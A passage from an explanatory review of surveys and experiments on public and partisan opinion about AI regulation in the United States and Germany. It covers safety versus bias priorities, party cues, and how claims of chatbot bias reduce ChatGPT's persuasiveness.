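Americans rated the reduction of bias almost as highly as safety. Support dropped for the fourth feature, portraying society as it ought to be. The American survey began eight days after Google switched off Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people. Those pictures made history look more diverse than it was, so they are a better example of the fourth feature than of bias reduction. The survey answers suggest that many Americans distinguish between correcting a bias and portraying an ideal society, which critics of "woke AI" often treat as the same thing.

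Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected Republicans to be more open to safety measures than to efforts against bias. Supporters of the Democrats in the United States and of the Greens in Germany rated all four features, including safety, higher than other people did. For bias, this gap was larger in Germany than in the United States, although American politicians had argued about the subject much more. Like the poll by Eichen and colleagues, the comparison adjusts for ideology, so it may understate party differences.

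This was a survey, not an experiment. Everyone rated all four features and could call them all important without giving anything up. The wording may also have hidden disagreement. A conservative could support reducing bias with left-wing bias in mind, while a liberal could count racist jokes as harmful content. The survey asked what people want from a product, not what they want the law to require.

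Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a conjoint experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In this design, participants choose between two invented proposals whose features vary at random and independently of each other, which lets researchers calculate how much each feature adds to a proposal's chances of being chosen. In December 2025, 14,239 people in seven countries chose between proposals that put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or technology companies, and worked either nationally or internationally.

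Proposals that put safety first were 12 percentage points more likely to win than those that put innovation first (roughly 56 percent to 44 percent). The other two features made about a quarter as much difference. Americans preferred safety to innovation and government authority to self-regulation. Across the countries, people on the left and right made similar choices. People who thought AI was risky or unpredictable favoured safety more strongly than others.

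The result fits the polls in which majorities of both American parties wanted stricter rules. But "left" and "right" mean different things in Brazil, China and the United States, and the proposals did not mention who supported them. An average can also hide a division, as in the invented example above. Americans overall had no clear preference between national and international rules, yet the Fox News poll of May 2026 found the parties on opposite sides of that question.

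Lundgren and Tallberg compared safety with innovation, not with reducing bias. To test whether safety and bias divide the parties differently, researchers could describe the same testing law to everyone, tell a random half that it was meant to prevent biological attacks and the other half that it was meant to prevent racial discrimination, and compare the gap between the parties in each group. None of these studies did that. The strongest evidence that the justification matters still comes from state legislatures such as Idaho's, where a bill passed unanimously after its sponsors stopped stressing racial bias. Legislators follow party arguments much more closely than most voters do, so voters may react differently.

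### Experiments that name a party

Three groups of researchers have run experiments that randomly linked a political party to AI in some way. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2024) linked a party to misconduct involving AI. In their first experiment, with 1,985 Americans, some participants read about campaigns that used AI to deceive voters, for instance with faked recordings. Of these participants, 38 percent agreed that the development and use of powerful AI should stop immediately, compared with 29 percent of those who read nothing.

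In the second experiment, 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents read that either Democratic or Republican candidates had used AI deceptively, or read nothing. Democrats' support for a ban rose whichever party was to blame, not mainly when it was the Republicans, as would be expected if people judged AI by the party that misused it. No group liked the guilty party less after learning about the deception, even when it was the party they opposed. Participants apparently blamed the technology more than the politicians.

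The experiment shows that mentioning a party does not automatically make people answer as partisans. But the texts did not include any party's position on regulation, so participants had no leader's view to follow. For example, a voter who learns that a Republican candidate used a fake recording still does not know what Republicans think of an AI law.

Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 voters in a national sample and in six states, five of them Republican-leaning. Both work for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that opposes federal preemption of state AI laws. They told each voter that a Democratic or Republican candidate held one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI laws, or speeding up permits for power plants that supply data centres. They then asked whether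 this made the voter more or less likely to support the candidate.

Supporting liability helped candidates with both Trump and Harris voters. Supporting preemption hurt Republican candidates in the states that Trump had won most easily, even among Republican voters. In Democratic-leaning states, however, Republican voters favoured Republican candidates who supported preemption.

Toscano and Stone acknowledge that people are bad at predicting how a single issue will affect their vote, so the differences between positions are more informative than the number of votes a candidate might gain or lose. The finding about Republican states comes from dividing the sample many times. Three positions, two candidate parties, two kinds of voter and three groups of states give 36 results to compare, and a few would look striking by chance. Because the experiment measured opinions about candidates, it cannot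 show whether a Republican who learned that the party's leaders supported preemption would come to like the policy.

In a separate part of the survey, voters read statements by well-known people without learning who had made them. Forty-four percent agreed with Josh Hawley's statement that AI works against "the working man", and 32 percent agreed with Marc Andreessen's that developing AI is a moral obligation. Leaving out the names was a fair way to compare the arguments. Showing the names to a random half of the voters would also have revealed how much agreement depends on the speaker.

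### Telling people that a chatbot is biased against them

The experiment closest to the dispute over "woke AI" is about trust in a chatbot. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed an economic question with ChatGPT. Each held a view that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control works as its supporters hope. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to argue truthfully for the economists' view.

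Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT was trained on data skewed toward the party they opposed. Others also read about the politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In this second group, participants closer to the Democrats saw a photograph of him with Trump, and those closer to the Republicans saw one of him with Nancy Pelosi. The table shows how far people moved from their original view on a scale from 0 to 4.

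| Message before the conversation | Average movement | Persuasion lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | |
| Data skewed toward the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, with Altman's politics and photograph | 0.86 | 28% |

The last figure is the lost movement divided by the original movement, (1.20 − 0.86) / 1.20, with a margin of error from 16 to 40 percent. The share of people who completely abandoned their view fell from 34 to 22 percent. A fourth group read a message that said chatbots have biases that companies try to correct, but didn't mention a party. Both partisan messages reduced persuasion significantly more than this message did, so the loss of persuasion came from the suggestion that the chatbot favoured the other side.

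Among people who read no message, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against them, as one would expect after years of complaints about "woke" chatbots. The messages worked on both groups, with no significant difference between the parties. People who saw the stronger message wrote more and argued more with ChatGPT, rather than simply ignoring what it wrote.

This is good evidence that a charge of partisan bias can change how people treat an AI system, at least for a few minutes. ChatGPT still had nearly three-quarters of its usual persuasive effect on people who had read the stronger message. The message also made people less favourable to politicians using AI to gather information on policy, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, usually considered a small effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison did not ask about regulating AI. Someone who distrusts ChatGPT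 might want stricter rules for its maker, or might distrust the officials who would write them.

None of these experiments called a policy "woke," linked a bill to effective altruists, or described open-model developers as reckless or as helping China. They therefore cannot show whether the labels in the disputes over SB 1047 or Kimi K3 changed anyone's mind.

A newer trial, Wang's (2026) *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, was designed to test identity more directly. Participants would reflect on an economic group they belong to, a cultural group they belong to, or neither. They would then answer questions about AI policy and divide $100 among four organisations that work on different consequences of AI. The registration, last updated in September 2026, reports no results. The planned sample is 600 to 800 people, which Wang calculates is enough to detect only fairly large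 differences (about half a standard deviation) between how the two identity groups react.

### Party cues on other issues

Ma and Miles (2025) randomly varied which party supported a hypothetical free trade agreement. People liked the agreement significantly less when their own party opposed it or the other party supported it. Trade agreements are analogous to AI laws in that both are technical and remote from most people's lives, though Americans have heard politicians argue about trade for much longer.

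Such experiments usually make the parties' positions very obvious. *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues* (Skytte, 2025) used a more realistic method, testing 70 published news articles about political proposals, and a second version of each without the references to the parties' positions, on 12,177 Americans. The cues had mostly modest effects on people's opinions, smaller than in many experiments with artificial texts. Real articles explain more about the policy, and the parties' positions in them are often vague.

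Chong and Mullinix (2019), in *Information and Issue Constraints on Party Cues*, found that party cues have less influence when people can easily tell whether a policy is liberal or conservative. A rule against racial bias in hiring software is easy to classify, so a statement from party leaders may add little. The release of model weights is much harder to classify because deregulation sounds conservative, sharing technology freely sounds left-wing, and politicians from both parties have taken each side. If the finding extends to AI policy, party leaders would have more influence on voters' views of open weights than on their views of most other AI questions.

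That prediction assumes that people use a party's position as a substitute for knowing about the policy. Tappin and McKay describe the results of earlier tests of this assumption as mixed, although it is old and plausible. The prediction also requires party leaders to take clear sides first. Jacobson and colleagues attribute some of the early agreement on AI in the states to the absence of established party cues. In 2026, Republicans in the same administration gave opposite advice on Chinese open models, so a voter who wanted to follow the party would not have known which position to take.

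If Skytte's results carry over, ordinary news about which party supports an AI bill would move voters by a small amount, probably less than the 14 points in the invented example. That effect would be small compared with the party gap of more than 20 points on whether the government has done enough to regulate AI. It could still determine whether most Republicans support a particular law, since on some questions only slightly more than half of them are in favor. A prominent and unambiguous cue, such as Trump attacking a bill by name for weeks, might have a larger effect, but the experiments on AI have not tested one.
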